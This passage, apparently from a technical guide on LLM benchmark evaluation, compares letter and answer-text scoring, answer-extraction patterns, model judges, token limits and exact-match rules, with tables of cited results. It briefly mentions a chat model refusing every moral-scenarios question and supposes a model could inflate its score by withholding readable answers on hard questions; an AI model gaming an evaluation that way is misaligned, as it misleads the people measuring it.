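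| OpenBookQA | 43.9 | 73.5 | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 62.6 | 89.1 | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 40.1 | 63.6 | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 65.6 | 58.1 | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 78.0 | 60.3 | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 70.8 | 34.4 | −36.4 |

On HellaSwag, these models score only about 9 points above guessing when scored by answer letter, but they pick the right ending 71% of the time when scored by answer text. Someone who saw only the letter scores would conclude that the models know a good deal of science and almost nothing about everyday events.

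Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by how models learn. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, and answer-text scoring on HellaSwag tests the same ability. Exam questions often require comparing the options, so the model has to see them together. Lee and colleagues add that binding can't be the whole explanation, because answer-text scoring sometimes works better even for models that bind letters well.

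Some of the gap on the exam-style benchmarks may come from the setup. The answer-text scores use per-token correction, which wasn't the best choice on ARC-Challenge for any of the 15 models Gu and colleagues tested. In the MMLU example Lee and colleagues print, the answer-text prompt is also only the question, without the "Answer:" included in the letter prompt. A better correction and prompt would probably narrow the gap, but they are unlikely to remove 36 points.

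The explanation also doesn't fit every result. In StoryCloze, models choose the ending of a short story, a task much like HellaSwag's, yet using letters raised Codex's score by 13 points. On HellaSwag, Codex reached 71.0% with letters and no examples, about twice the average for the 22 newer models. So the disadvantage of letters on continuation tasks depends on the model as well as the task.

Adding solved examples to the prompt reduces the differences between the methods. Lee and colleagues tried one, two, five and ten examples, and scores generally rose more with whichever method had done worse. Even with ten examples, models often still scored lower with that method than with the better one.

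The researchers then chose a method separately for each question. Their hand-written rules had mostly lowered accuracy, so they trained a small classifier on the models' results. They labeled a training question "letter" if the model got it right only with letters and gave the correct answer a higher probability that way, and they applied the same rule to answer text. When both methods were right, they chose the one that gave the correct answer a clearly larger lead over the second-ranked option. Compared with using the better single method throughout, the classifier raised average accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA. It gained less than a point on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, and lost 1.2 points on MMLU.

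These gains call for caution because Lee and colleagues list "the index of the answer" among the classifier's inputs. If this means the position of the correct option, the classifier has information that no evaluator should use. For example, a model that always outputs A is right whenever the correct answer is A, so a classifier given the key can send exactly those questions to letter scoring and raise the score without matching method to question any better. The largest gains do come where letter scoring is weak. On WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score about 50%, Qwen3 0.6B scored 52.9% with its better method and 81.2% with the classifier. A better fit between question and format is unlikely to explain such a large jump.

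Developers had already changed scoring methods as models improved. Gu and colleagues describe how ARC-Challenge scoring moved from answer text to letters around 2024, often without a change in the benchmark's name. Meta scored Llama 3 8B by letter and reported 78.6%, while Hugging Face's leaderboard scored it by answer text and reported 60.2%. Both used 25 solved examples. The switch could also change the gap between models. Llama 3 8B and the older Llama 2 13B were less than a point apart on the leaderboard, but Llama 3 8B led by 11 points in Meta's results.

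Llama 3 70B, the strongest model in that study, scored 93.7% with letters but 69.0% with answer text, which means almost five times as many errors. The eight weakest of the 15 models scored near chance on ARC-Challenge with letters, while their answer-text scores showed that they knew some of the material. OLMES therefore runs both methods and reports the higher score. This avoids penalizing a model for the format that suits it less, but two scores in the same column may come from different methods.

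### When the first token isn't the answer

An instruction-tuned model may start its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer. The letter probabilities at the first position then describe a reply that the model would rarely write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first-token choice differs from the written answer. They told six chat models to give only a letter, recorded the first-token choice, and then let each model write its answer. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in the text. The table gives the results for MMLU without solved examples.

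| Model | Choices that differ | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9 | 66.3 |

For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two methods disagreed on half the questions, but their accuracy differed by only 6.1 points. On many of those questions, both answers were wrong. On others, only the first token was right, which offset some of the cases where only the written answer was right. Two methods can therefore have similar accuracy but choose different answers on many questions, which matters for anyone studying individual answers.

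The written answer isn't always the better guide to what a model knows. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written accuracy was zero, but first-token scoring still counted some of its answers as correct. Whether a refusal should count as a wrong answer depends on the purpose of the test, and it should if the aim is to find out what users will see.

Some models produce other tokens before the answer letter. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) noticed that Llama 2 chat models start with a space token and that Gemma 7B usually repeats "Answer:" before the letter. Gemma scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer, and the two methods gave different answers on 56.8% of questions. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made their choices slightly more stable when the researchers altered the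 questions, but the written answers were still more stable.

Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, can cause the same failure on a larger scale. When software wraps a question in a chat template, the next token starts the model's reply and may no longer complete "Answer:". Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways.

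| Prompt | How the software got the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | extracted from the written response | 77.2% |
| Chat template, five examples | extracted from the written response | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five examples | letter probabilities | 75.8% |
| Chat template | letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

The third row shows that letter scoring works well with this model when the prompt leads directly to a letter. The last row is for the same weights and questions, but the score is below the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the model knew nothing about the subjects.

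Verma found a much smaller gap between written-answer and first-position letter scores for other models, at 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. The Mistral figure fits the earlier results, in which Mistral models usually started with the letter. Verma didn't isolate the cause of the difference between families, but one possibility is that Qwen3 models can open a reply with a block of reasoning, which would put the letter far from the first position. Because the gap varies so much, no fixed correction can convert one score into the other. Verma recommends checking a small sample by hand for each new model family to confirm that the answer appears where the software searches for it.

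The software can also read the letter probabilities after the model has worked through the question in writing. In *Mind the Gap*, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 63.9% to 70.1%, and the placement of the space no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. However, the model must generate a full response for every question, which removes most of the computational savings of letter scoring.

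## Extracting the chosen option from a written response

Generate-and-extract scoring needs only the model's written response, but its scores depend on the extractor. Both pattern-based extractors and language models used as extractors can miss a correct answer that the response plainly states, or credit an answer that the response never gave.

### From the end of the response to a letter

A response ends when the model produces its end-of-text token, writes a stop string chosen by the evaluator, or reaches a limit on new tokens. Stop strings keep base models from writing another question. One set of MMLU settings for the EleutherAI harness, copied to Hugging Face under the title *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, uses "Q:" as a stop string because the prompt puts it before the question. A model that writes "Q:" while restating the question is also cut off before it answers.

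Reasoning models usually write their working between two markers and then give a final reply. Scoring software can delete everything up to the closing marker. Otherwise, the extractor may pick up an option from the working that differs from the final answer. If the model never writes the closing marker, there is no final reply to search.

The software may then remove bold formatting and LaTeX commands such as `\boxed{}`, which draws a box around a mathematical result. Some scripts also replace each option's text with its letter, starting with the longest option in case it contains a shorter one.

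Extractors search the response using regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text. They often try several in order, from specific to general. The first might look for "The correct answer is (A)", a later one for a line that contains only a letter, and the last for any letter from A to D. The later patterns can find answers in badly formatted responses, but they also match letters that were not meant as answers, such as the "A" that begins "A mineral's luster is visible".

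A pattern can match several times in one response. Keeping the first match suits a model that answers and then explains. Keeping the last match suits a model that reasons first or corrects itself, but it fails when the response ends with a rejected option, as in "The answer is (A). Hardness needs a scratch test, which rules out (D)."

When no pattern matches, the extractor reports that it found no answer, and the software usually counts the response as wrong.

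### Two public extractors on four responses

The harness settings contain two rules and report an accuracy for each. The strict rule looks for one of four phrases: "The answer is", "answer is", "The answer:" or "The final answer:". Each has a pattern of this form:

`(?<=The answer is )(.*)(?=.)`

The first part requires the phrase, `(.*)` captures the rest of the line, and `(?=.)` requires at least one more character after the captured text. The software then compares the captured text with the answer key, which is "(A)" for the mineral question, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The flexible rule looks for a capital letter in round brackets and keeps the last one:

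`(\([A-Z]\))`

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* (2025) comes from a library for training models by reinforcement learning. Its clean-up function strips bold type and common LaTeX commands. Its English pattern, without the alternatives for other scripts, looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter:

`(?i)Answer\s*:[ \t]*([A-D])`

The table shows the three patterns applied to four invented responses to the mineral question, where A is luster and D is hardness. Each response ultimately chooses the correct answer.

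| Response | Harness, strict | Harness, flexible | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer: A. | "A", right | nothing | "A", right |
| The final answer: `$\boxed{A}$`. | the whole boxed expression, wrong | nothing | "A", right |
| The final answer: luster. | "luster", wrong | nothing | nothing |
| The answer is (D). No, that needs a scratch test, so the answer is (A). | everything from "(D)" to "(A)", wrong | "(A)", right | nothing |

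The flexible column shows only what the pattern finds. The harness applies the pattern through custom code that can fall back on other searches, which may recover some of the missed answers.

Several of these results depend on punctuation. NVIDIA's pattern requires the letter straight after the colon, so it matches "Answer: A" but not "Answer: (A)", while the flexible pattern requires the brackets. The strict pattern captures the whole line, so "The answer is (A), because luster is visible" fails. "The answer is A" also fails if the response ends there without a full stop, because the pattern requires a character after the captured text. The only character left is the A itself, so the pattern captures nothing.

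Each tool pairs its extraction patterns with its own prompt, and models tend to copy the prompt's format. The harness prompt lists the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on, which makes brackets in the response more likely. But it ends with "Let's think step by step" and doesn't include instructions for presenting the answer.

Pattern matching can also mark a wrong response as correct. *eval_multi_choice*, a scoring function on the Weights & Biases platform, looks for "Final Answer:" followed by a letter from A to F, ignoring capitalization, and converts the letter to a capital. It doesn't check whether the letter stands alone, so it reads "Final Answer: all of them" as A, which earns the point on the mineral question.

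### How extraction errors change the score

Three quantities describe what an extractor does to a score. Let a be the share of responses that state the right answer, r the chance that the extractor recovers such an answer, and f the chance that it reads any other response as right. Then

measured accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × f

Suppose model X states the right answer more often than model Y but formats its responses less predictably.

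| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| States the right answer (a) | 80% | 76% |
| Right answers recovered (r) | 85% | 98% |
| Other responses read as right (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Measured accuracy | 68.4% | 75.0% |

For X, the score is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.684. X is four points more accurate than the other model but scores almost seven points lower. The extractor would have to recover about 93% of X's right answers for the two models to tie. On a test as large as MMLU, the standard error of each score is below half a point, so the false lead would look much too large to be due to chance.

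Using the same rule for every model is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because r and f should also be about the same across models. This can justify different patterns for different models. The catalogue in NVIDIA's *simple evals* lists a version of MMLU with custom extraction patterns for Llama 4. Such patterns may correct a real disadvantage, or they may give one model a more forgiving extractor than the others. Readers can only tell which if someone has checked the extractor against human readings of each model's responses.

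Human readings also make it possible to estimate a by solving the formula:

a = (measured accuracy − f) / (r − f)

For X this gives (0.684 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02) = 0.80. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of r and f. If someone reads 200 of X's right responses and finds that the extractor recovered 85% of them, the standard error of r is 2.5 points, which adds about 2.4 points of uncertainty to the estimate of a. Fixing the extractor is usually better than correcting its scores.

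If the extractor picks a random option whenever it finds no answer, each unreadable response to a four-option question has a 25% chance of credit. A model that never gives a readable answer then scores 25% on average, the same as a model that formats every answer correctly but guesses at random. If unreadable responses were counted as wrong, the first model would score 0%.

### Five rules for five reasoning models

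Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, measured the effect of extraction rules on MMLU. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 and two 8-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, all of which reason before answering, and scored them with five rules:

| Rule | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| strict-match | text after a phrase such as "The answer is" |
| flexible-extract | a letter in round brackets, near the end |
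| instructed-format | a letter in an "answer" field, which the prompt asks for |
| answer-is-correct | many phrasings, such as "correct answer is A" or "A is the correct answer" |
| last-extract | the last capital letter from A to D that stands alone |

The first two come from the EleutherAI harness. Qwen's developers recommend the third. Jo and colleagues wrote the last two as improved versions of the harness rules.

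The models' ranking depended on the extraction rule. From highest to lowest score, the order of the Qwen3 models was 8B, 32B, 14B with strict-match; 8B, 14B, 32B with flexible-extract; and 14B, 32B, 8B with answer-is-correct. The 14B model also came first with last-extract. The two DeepSeek models changed places as well.

The extraction rules gave different results on one response from Qwen3-32B, in which the final answer was in a LaTeX box and consisted of the option's text instead of its letter. Strict-match found no answer. Answer-is-correct missed the final answer but found another one in the model's reasoning. Instructed-format extracted the text in the box, which didn't match an option letter. Last-extract returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in the option's text. Only flexible-extract found the model's final answer.

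Extraction can also fail on questions that ask which statement is *not* correct. While working through the options, a model may well write "B is correct", meaning that B is a true statement and so not the answer. A rule that searches for "is correct" can then return B as the model's answer.

Jo and colleagues propose asking the model again, giving it the original question and its own response, followed by "Answer:", with its reasoning switched off. The software can then use letter scoring for multiple-choice questions, with the model's working already in the prompt. The table gives MMLU accuracy for this method, for each model's best extraction rule, and for ordinary letter scoring without reasoning.

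| Model | Letter scoring, no reasoning | Reasoning, best rule | Reasoning, asked again | Gain over best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.4 | 82.1 | 87.1 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.7 | 83.8 | 85.0 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 82.1 | 83.3 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 66.2 | 77.6 | 80.7 | +3.1 |

The comparison is hard for the new method to win, because "best rule" means the rule that gave each model its highest score. An evaluator who had to pick one rule in advance would usually get lower scores.

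The Qwen3 models rank by size under the new method, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign that the earlier order was an artifact of extraction. That is plausible, but it assumes that larger models score higher, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test, and a 14B model can beat a 32B one. Their manual check is better evidence. They read 300 responses on which the rule and the new method disagreed and recorded the answer each response gave. The new method matched the human reading far more often. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it can't be used to estimate how often both methods extracted the same wrong answer.

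Asking again might also raise scores by giving the model a second attempt at the question. To see how much this final step contributes, Jo and colleagues had other models read the responses and choose the option. When Gemma 3 1B read Qwen3-32B's responses, the score was 86.9%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B read its own. A model with one billion parameters could hardly score that high on MMLU from its own knowledge, so nearly all of the score must come from the responses.

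The score still depends somewhat on which model extracts the chosen option. Qwen3-32B's score ranged from 84.2% to 87.4% across eight extracting models. The Llama-based DeepSeek model scored 68.8% when it extracted its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B extracted them. Qwen3-8B, the stronger extractor, may have identified the chosen options more accurately, or it may have answered some questions itself. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for extraction, so that its score doesn't include answers supplied by another model.

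The method needs an extra run for every question, and the second answer sometimes contradicts the one stated in the response. In those cases, the score is based on an answer that the response did not give.

The effects were larger on MMLU-Pro. The next table gives some of the scores for the Qwen3 models.

| Method | 32B | 14B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| flexible-extract | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |
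| instructed-format | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 |
| answer-is-correct | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| The harness's own MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Asking again | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 |

The 32B model's highest score is about five times its lowest. Instructed-format is one of the weaker methods here even though its prompt specifies an answer format, so asking for a format doesn't ensure that the extractor will find the answer.

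Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent benchmarks, reported a score of 79.8% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro. When Jo and colleagues applied the company's extraction rules to their own run, they got 63.0%. They think more detailed prompts probably raised the published score. Their own limit of 4,096 tokens per response may also have lowered their score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now allows reasoning models as many output tokens as their developers permit.

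### Language models as extractors

A language model can recognize that "it has to be the first one" means A, but few patterns would match that phrase. Many evaluators therefore try patterns first and use a model for the responses that no pattern matches.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, used this combination for multiple-choice and numerical questions. They sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the programming interface and through the chat website. Because the website adds formatting and citations, they reduced its responses to plain text and used the same extractor for both. When the patterns couldn't find an answer, GPT-4o mini extracted it. They extracted an answer from 99.9% of responses. Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the programming interface than through the website.

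An extraction rate is the share of responses from which the extractor returned something. An extractor that always returned A would have a rate of 100%, so the rate doesn't show that the returned answers were right. Wang and colleagues therefore read 1,280 responses by hand and agreed with the extractor on 98.7% of them, leaving about 17 disagreements. For most benchmarks, they read responses from the lowest-scoring runs that had been scored as wrong or unreadable. This is a good way to find right answers that the extractor missed, but it can't find wrong responses that the extractor credited, so the 98.7% is much stronger evidence about r than about f.

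Some model-based judges do far worse. Jo and colleagues tested several on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, where the judge has to decide whether a response means the same as the answer key. For the same responses from Qwen3-32B, measured accuracy was 3.1% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 49.5% with Qwen3-14B, and 93.9% with the Llama-based DeepSeek model. People who read 100 responses per judge found that Qwen3-32B tended to reject correct answers and the DeepSeek model tended to accept wrong ones. The judges' knowledge can't explain such differences in measured accuracy.

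xVerify, a model trained specifically to check answers, gave four of the five tested models a score of exactly 0.0%. Jo and colleagues describe this as a bias towards "incorrect". Four scores of exactly zero look more like a mismatch between xVerify and the way they set it up, so the result says little about how well xVerify works when properly configured. It does show that a model-based scorer can fail completely without producing any error message. Reading a few dozen responses would have exposed the problem.

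Pattern matching sometimes works better than a small model trained to extract answers. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, trained several small classifiers to match written responses to the options of questionnaires originally meant for people. On three datasets with options of varying complexity, the best classifier did worse than a simple rule that searched the response for the options. This doesn't settle the question for MMLU, since exam options differ from questionnaire options and larger extractors may do better, but it is a reason to include a rule-based extractor in any comparison.

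A pattern's mistakes are also easier to predict than a language model's. The pattern makes the same mistake every time, and anyone can read it to see why. A language model handles more phrasings, but a new version of the grading model can change scores even if the tested model's responses stay the same. Artificial Analysis uses patterns for its multiple-choice tests and a language model for open-ended questions.

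### Responses that stop too early

An extractor cannot find an answer if the model reaches its token limit before writing one. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with numerical answers, keeping the prompts and extraction rule the same and varying only the limit on new tokens.

| Limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
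| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Someone who saw only the first score would conclude that the model couldn't do arithmetic. The score at 256 tokens is more likely to mislead, because solving half of the problems is a plausible result and only the last column shows that most responses hit the limit.

At 256 tokens, 40.8% of responses finished, but 51.55% of all responses were scored as correct, so at least a tenth were both cut off and scored as correct. In some, the model had probably stated its answer and was still writing. In others, the extractor may have picked up the right number from unfinished working. Verma also ran the model with its reasoning switched on and the same limit. Every response hit the limit before the reasoning ended, so the model never began a final answer, but accuracy was still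 8.4%. Those correct scores must all have come from numbers in the reasoning.

A generous token limit need not make responses much longer. When Verma raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew from 290 to 293 tokens because the model nearly always stopped by itself. Only seven final answers changed, and none went from wrong to right. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate sample of questions until hardly any responses hit it and accuracy stops rising, then reporting the limit and the share of responses that reached it. The right limit depends on the model and the task. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* allows eight tokens on ARC-Challenge, which is enough for a model that begins with the letter but would cut off one that explains its choice first.

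Raising the token limit doesn't help every response. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU responses that Jo and colleagues collected were cut off before the reasoning finished, mostly because the model had started to repeat itself. Users would notice this failure too, and a higher limit would only prolong the repetition.

The extraction rule determines whether an unfinished response is counted as missing an answer or as wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, answer-is-correct found no answer in 55.3% of the unfinished responses. For the Llama-based model, flexible-extract found no answer in only 7.8%, but it extracted a wrong letter from 65.7%. A rule that accepts almost any letter turns missing answers into wrong ones, which leaves accuracy about the same but hides the fact that the model didn't finish its response.

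Unfinished responses explain only part of the improvement Jo and colleagues got by asking again. For Qwen3-32B, 2.8% of responses were unfinished, and the best rule already scored 37.1% of those as right. Getting the rest right would add at most 1.8 points, but asking again added 5.0.

### Asking for a fixed format

Evaluators can make extraction easier by telling the model how to format its answer. The prompt in the UK AI Security Institute's version of ARC requires the entire response to be "ANSWER:" followed by a letter. Almost any extraction pattern can match that, but a model without a separate reasoning phase then can't work through the question in writing before it answers.

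A strict format raises r and may lower a. Suppose a model is right 74% of the time when it must answer with only a letter, and the extractor recovers 99% of those right answers. When the model can reason first, it is right 82% of the time, but the extractor recovers only 90% of the right answers. With f at 2%, the measured accuracies are 73.8% and 74.2%. The scores differ by only 0.4 percentage points, although the model is right 8 points more often when it can reason.

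Jo and colleagues' results suggest that skipping the reasoning can lower accuracy substantially. With the best extraction rule, reasoning raised MMLU accuracy over plain letter scoring by 3.7 points for Qwen3-32B and by 8.1 to 11.8 points for the other four models. These differences also include the effect of extraction errors, so the benefit of reasoning alone was probably larger.

A common compromise is to let the model reason freely but prescribe the format of its last line. The Inspect evaluation harness, for example, has a scorer for prompts that tell the model to end with "ANSWER:" and its choice. This makes the choice easy to extract, provided that the model follows the instruction and doesn't run out of tokens before the last line.

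### Counting missing answers

Some models will still leave out the requested line. One view is that this is a real failure and should score zero, because a program that needs a letter can't use an essay, however accurate, and following a simple instruction is part of what people want from a model. A fixed penalty also spares evaluators from deciding case by case what a vague response meant.

However, MMLU and ARC are supposed to measure knowledge and reasoning. If a model writes the correct answer, "luster", and gets no credit, its score suggests that it doesn't know the answer. The penalty can also depend on the evaluator's choice of pattern, which might accept "Answer: A" but reject "Answer: (A)". Developers can then raise a score by training the model to use the expected format, without improving its knowledge of science.

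A model makes a mistake if it ignores a clear instruction about answer format, but the harness prompt that ends with "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify a format, so a response that the harness's patterns don't match hasn't broken any instruction. Artificial Analysis aims not to penalize responses that correctly follow its prompts, and it tests instruction-following with a separate benchmark. Verma likewise recommends using the same validated extractor for all models unless the study is meant to measure how well they follow a format.

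According to UK AISI's *Scorers*, part of the documentation for Inspect, a response without the required pattern counts as incorrect but also gets the label "invalid_response_format". An empty response gets the label "no_response". Accuracy is the same as if these responses were simply marked wrong, but readers can see how many of the errors were failures of format. By contrast, *eval_multi_choice* raises an error when it finds no letter, so the surrounding software determines whether the question is marked wrong, retried or dropped from the results.

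Leaving out questions with no readable answer can inflate the score. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and gives no readable answer to 10, its accuracy is 70% over all the questions and 77.8% over the readable ones. If only readable answers counted, a model could raise its score by failing to give one whenever a question is hard. Reporting 70% accuracy alongside the 10% of questions with no readable answer avoids this. It also shows how much the score could be understated. If the extractor read the other 90 responses correctly, the model stated the right answer to between 70% and 80% of the questions.

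## Exact match on short answers, and what changes when the options are removed

Many benchmarks ask for a short answer without listing options. The scoring software has to find the answer in the response and decide whether it means the same as the answer key. This comparison is trivial when the answer is a letter, but a name, date or fraction can be written correctly in many ways.

### Comparing two strings

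SQuAD, TriviaQA and DROP are question sets that test reading comprehension. *SQuAD* (2016) set the scoring rules that the other two adapted. Its exact match rule allows several accepted answers per question, and a softer measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words.

The official SQuAD code, which Hugging Face hosts, cleans up the model's answer and the key in the same way. Suppose the key is "monsoon trough" and the model writes "The movement of the Monsoon Trough."

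| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Change to lower case | the movement of the monsoon trough. |
| Delete punctuation | the movement of the monsoon trough |
| Delete "a", "an" and "the", then extra spaces | movement of monsoon trough |

The result differs from "monsoon trough", so exact match gives zero. *SQuAD* uses these two phrases to illustrate how people who agree on an answer can still fail to match. For F1, the code computes precision, the share of the model's words that are in the key (2 of 4), and recall, the share of the key's words that are in the model's answer (2 of 2):

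F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67

The same code also accepts some wrong answers. It deletes decimal points along with other punctuation, so "3.5 million" and "35 million" both become "35 million" and match exactly. It removes the A in "vitamin A" as an article, so "vitamin" alone earns full credit. "Not the monsoon trough" gets an F1 of 0.80, higher than the score of the correct phrase in the table.

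When the SQuAD researchers scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. A model could therefore score well below 100% without being worse than a person.

*DROP* (2019), whose questions require counting and arithmetic, keeps SQuAD's exact match but sets F1 to zero when the numbers differ. Under SQuAD's rule, "5 field goals" would get an F1 of 0.67 against a key of "4 field goals". When an answer has a Wikipedia page, *TriviaQA* (2017) also accepts the other names that Wikipedia lists for it. In *What's in a Name?* (2021), one model's exact match on TriviaQA was 49.31% with a single accepted answer, 51.75% with aliases from the database Freebase, and 54.13% with aliases from Wikipedia.

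Scores with the same name can be computed using different clean-up rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024), which describes an evaluation library, gives an example in which the two answers differ only by the word "the" in "the Antarctic". The library's F1 counts "the" as a word and gives 0.67, whereas SQuAD's code would delete it and give 1.

Base models often keep writing after the answer, which makes a correct response fail exact match. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) therefore adds a measure called Contains, which checks whether an accepted answer appears anywhere in the response. Contains accepts correct answers with extra text, but it also credits a response that lists the right answer among several candidates or mentions it only to reject it.

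### Finding the number in a worked solution

The reference solutions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, end with four hash signs and the answer, as in "#### 18". *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026) describes the official scorer, which finds the first marker followed by one space and a number, deletes any commas, and compares the remaining text with the key. If the key is 6, "Answer: 6" and "#### $6" both fail.

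XTuner, a library for training models, has a similar strict rule and a flexible rule that takes the last number in the response. The next table shows what its code returns for five invented response endings when the correct answer is 18.

| End of the response | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| #### 18 | "18", right | "18", right |
| #### $18 | nothing | "18", right |
| She earns 18 dollars a day. | nothing | "18", right |
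| The answer is 18. | nothing | "18.", wrong |
| #### 18, then "Confidence: 95%" on a new line | "18", right | "95", wrong |

The fourth answer fails both rules. The flexible pattern includes the full stop in the number, and the code compares text rather than values, so "18." does not match "18".

The last ending comes from *vSkipper* (2026), a study of models that skip some of their layers to save time, which compares a base model with a modified checkpoint. The checkpoint scores 5.5 points below the base model under the EleutherAI harness's flexible rule and 5.3 points above it under the strict rule. The checkpoint adds a confidence figure after its answer, which causes the flexible rule to extract the wrong number. In about 20% of its responses, the base model omits the marker or follows it with something like a dollar sign, which the strict rule can't parse. Each rule penalizes a different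 model, so neither comparison is fair.

The study solves this by applying the strict rule first and using the last number only if that rule finds nothing. *zip2zip++* (2026) adopts a similar rule. One model with 14 billion parameters scored 49% with the last number, 66% with the strict rule and 70% with the combination. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) tries several patterns before taking a number from the end of the text. It also reports a loose score that needs only a substring match, because Gemma 3 models did badly under strict scoring. A plain substring search can mark a wrong answer correct, since "18" is also part of "180".

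### One set of responses, three scores

Most comparisons of scoring rules also change something else, such as the prompt or the model. Verma avoided this by having Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K questions once and scoring the saved responses with three rules.

| Rule | Responses scored as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
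| Loose: "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, then the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The whole 35.78-point range comes from the scoring. The marker rule missed responses that put their final value somewhere else. The loose rule did worst even though it accepts the most phrasings, because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. For example, an equals-sign pattern can stop at any of the lines like "3 × 6 = 18" that come before the final answer.

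The last-number rule scored highest, but it may not be the most accurate. It marked 127 responses as wrong, and the score doesn't show how many of those the model got wrong and how many the rule misread. In a companion book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma warns that this rule almost always returns something, which can be a number from the middle of the working. The rule suits Qwen3-8B, which tends to end on the answer, but would fail badly on a model that ends with its confidence. The book recommends asking for the answer in a LaTeX box and treating the response as unreadable if the box is missing or malformed.

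### Checking whether two expressions are equal

In harder mathematics, text comparison can reject a correct answer even after the extractor finds it, because 1/2, 0.5 and `\frac{1}{2}` are different strings. An equivalence checker converts the model's answer and the answer key into symbolic expressions and tests whether they are equal.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure using Math-Verify, an open-source checker. The software extracts the answer that follows the model's reasoning, parses it, and accepts it if the parsed text equals the key. If the two differ, it runs Math-Verify's own equality test. The Skywork team had to wrap the key in a LaTeX box before parsing it, because parsing it directly could change the expression.

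These checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct, but that they accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that the share of correct answers accepted fell to 78% on a difficult mathematics set, and warns that the problem grows as models become stronger. If a checker accepts 88% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time scores about 70%.

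According to *TinyV* (2025), the most common cause of these wrong rejections is a difference in language, for example when the key or the response contains ordinary words. Differences in formatting and notation come next.

Scoring rules sometimes accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites one chain of rules that accepted answers off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more, so it would accept 12,346 when the key was 12,345. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would produce this error.

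### Two corrections to a public leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked thousands of open models on the same tests. Its staff twice found that a scoring rule had distorted the results.

The first case involved DROP, which Hugging Face added to its Open LLM Leaderboard in the autumn of 2023. Most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* traces the low scores to two faults.

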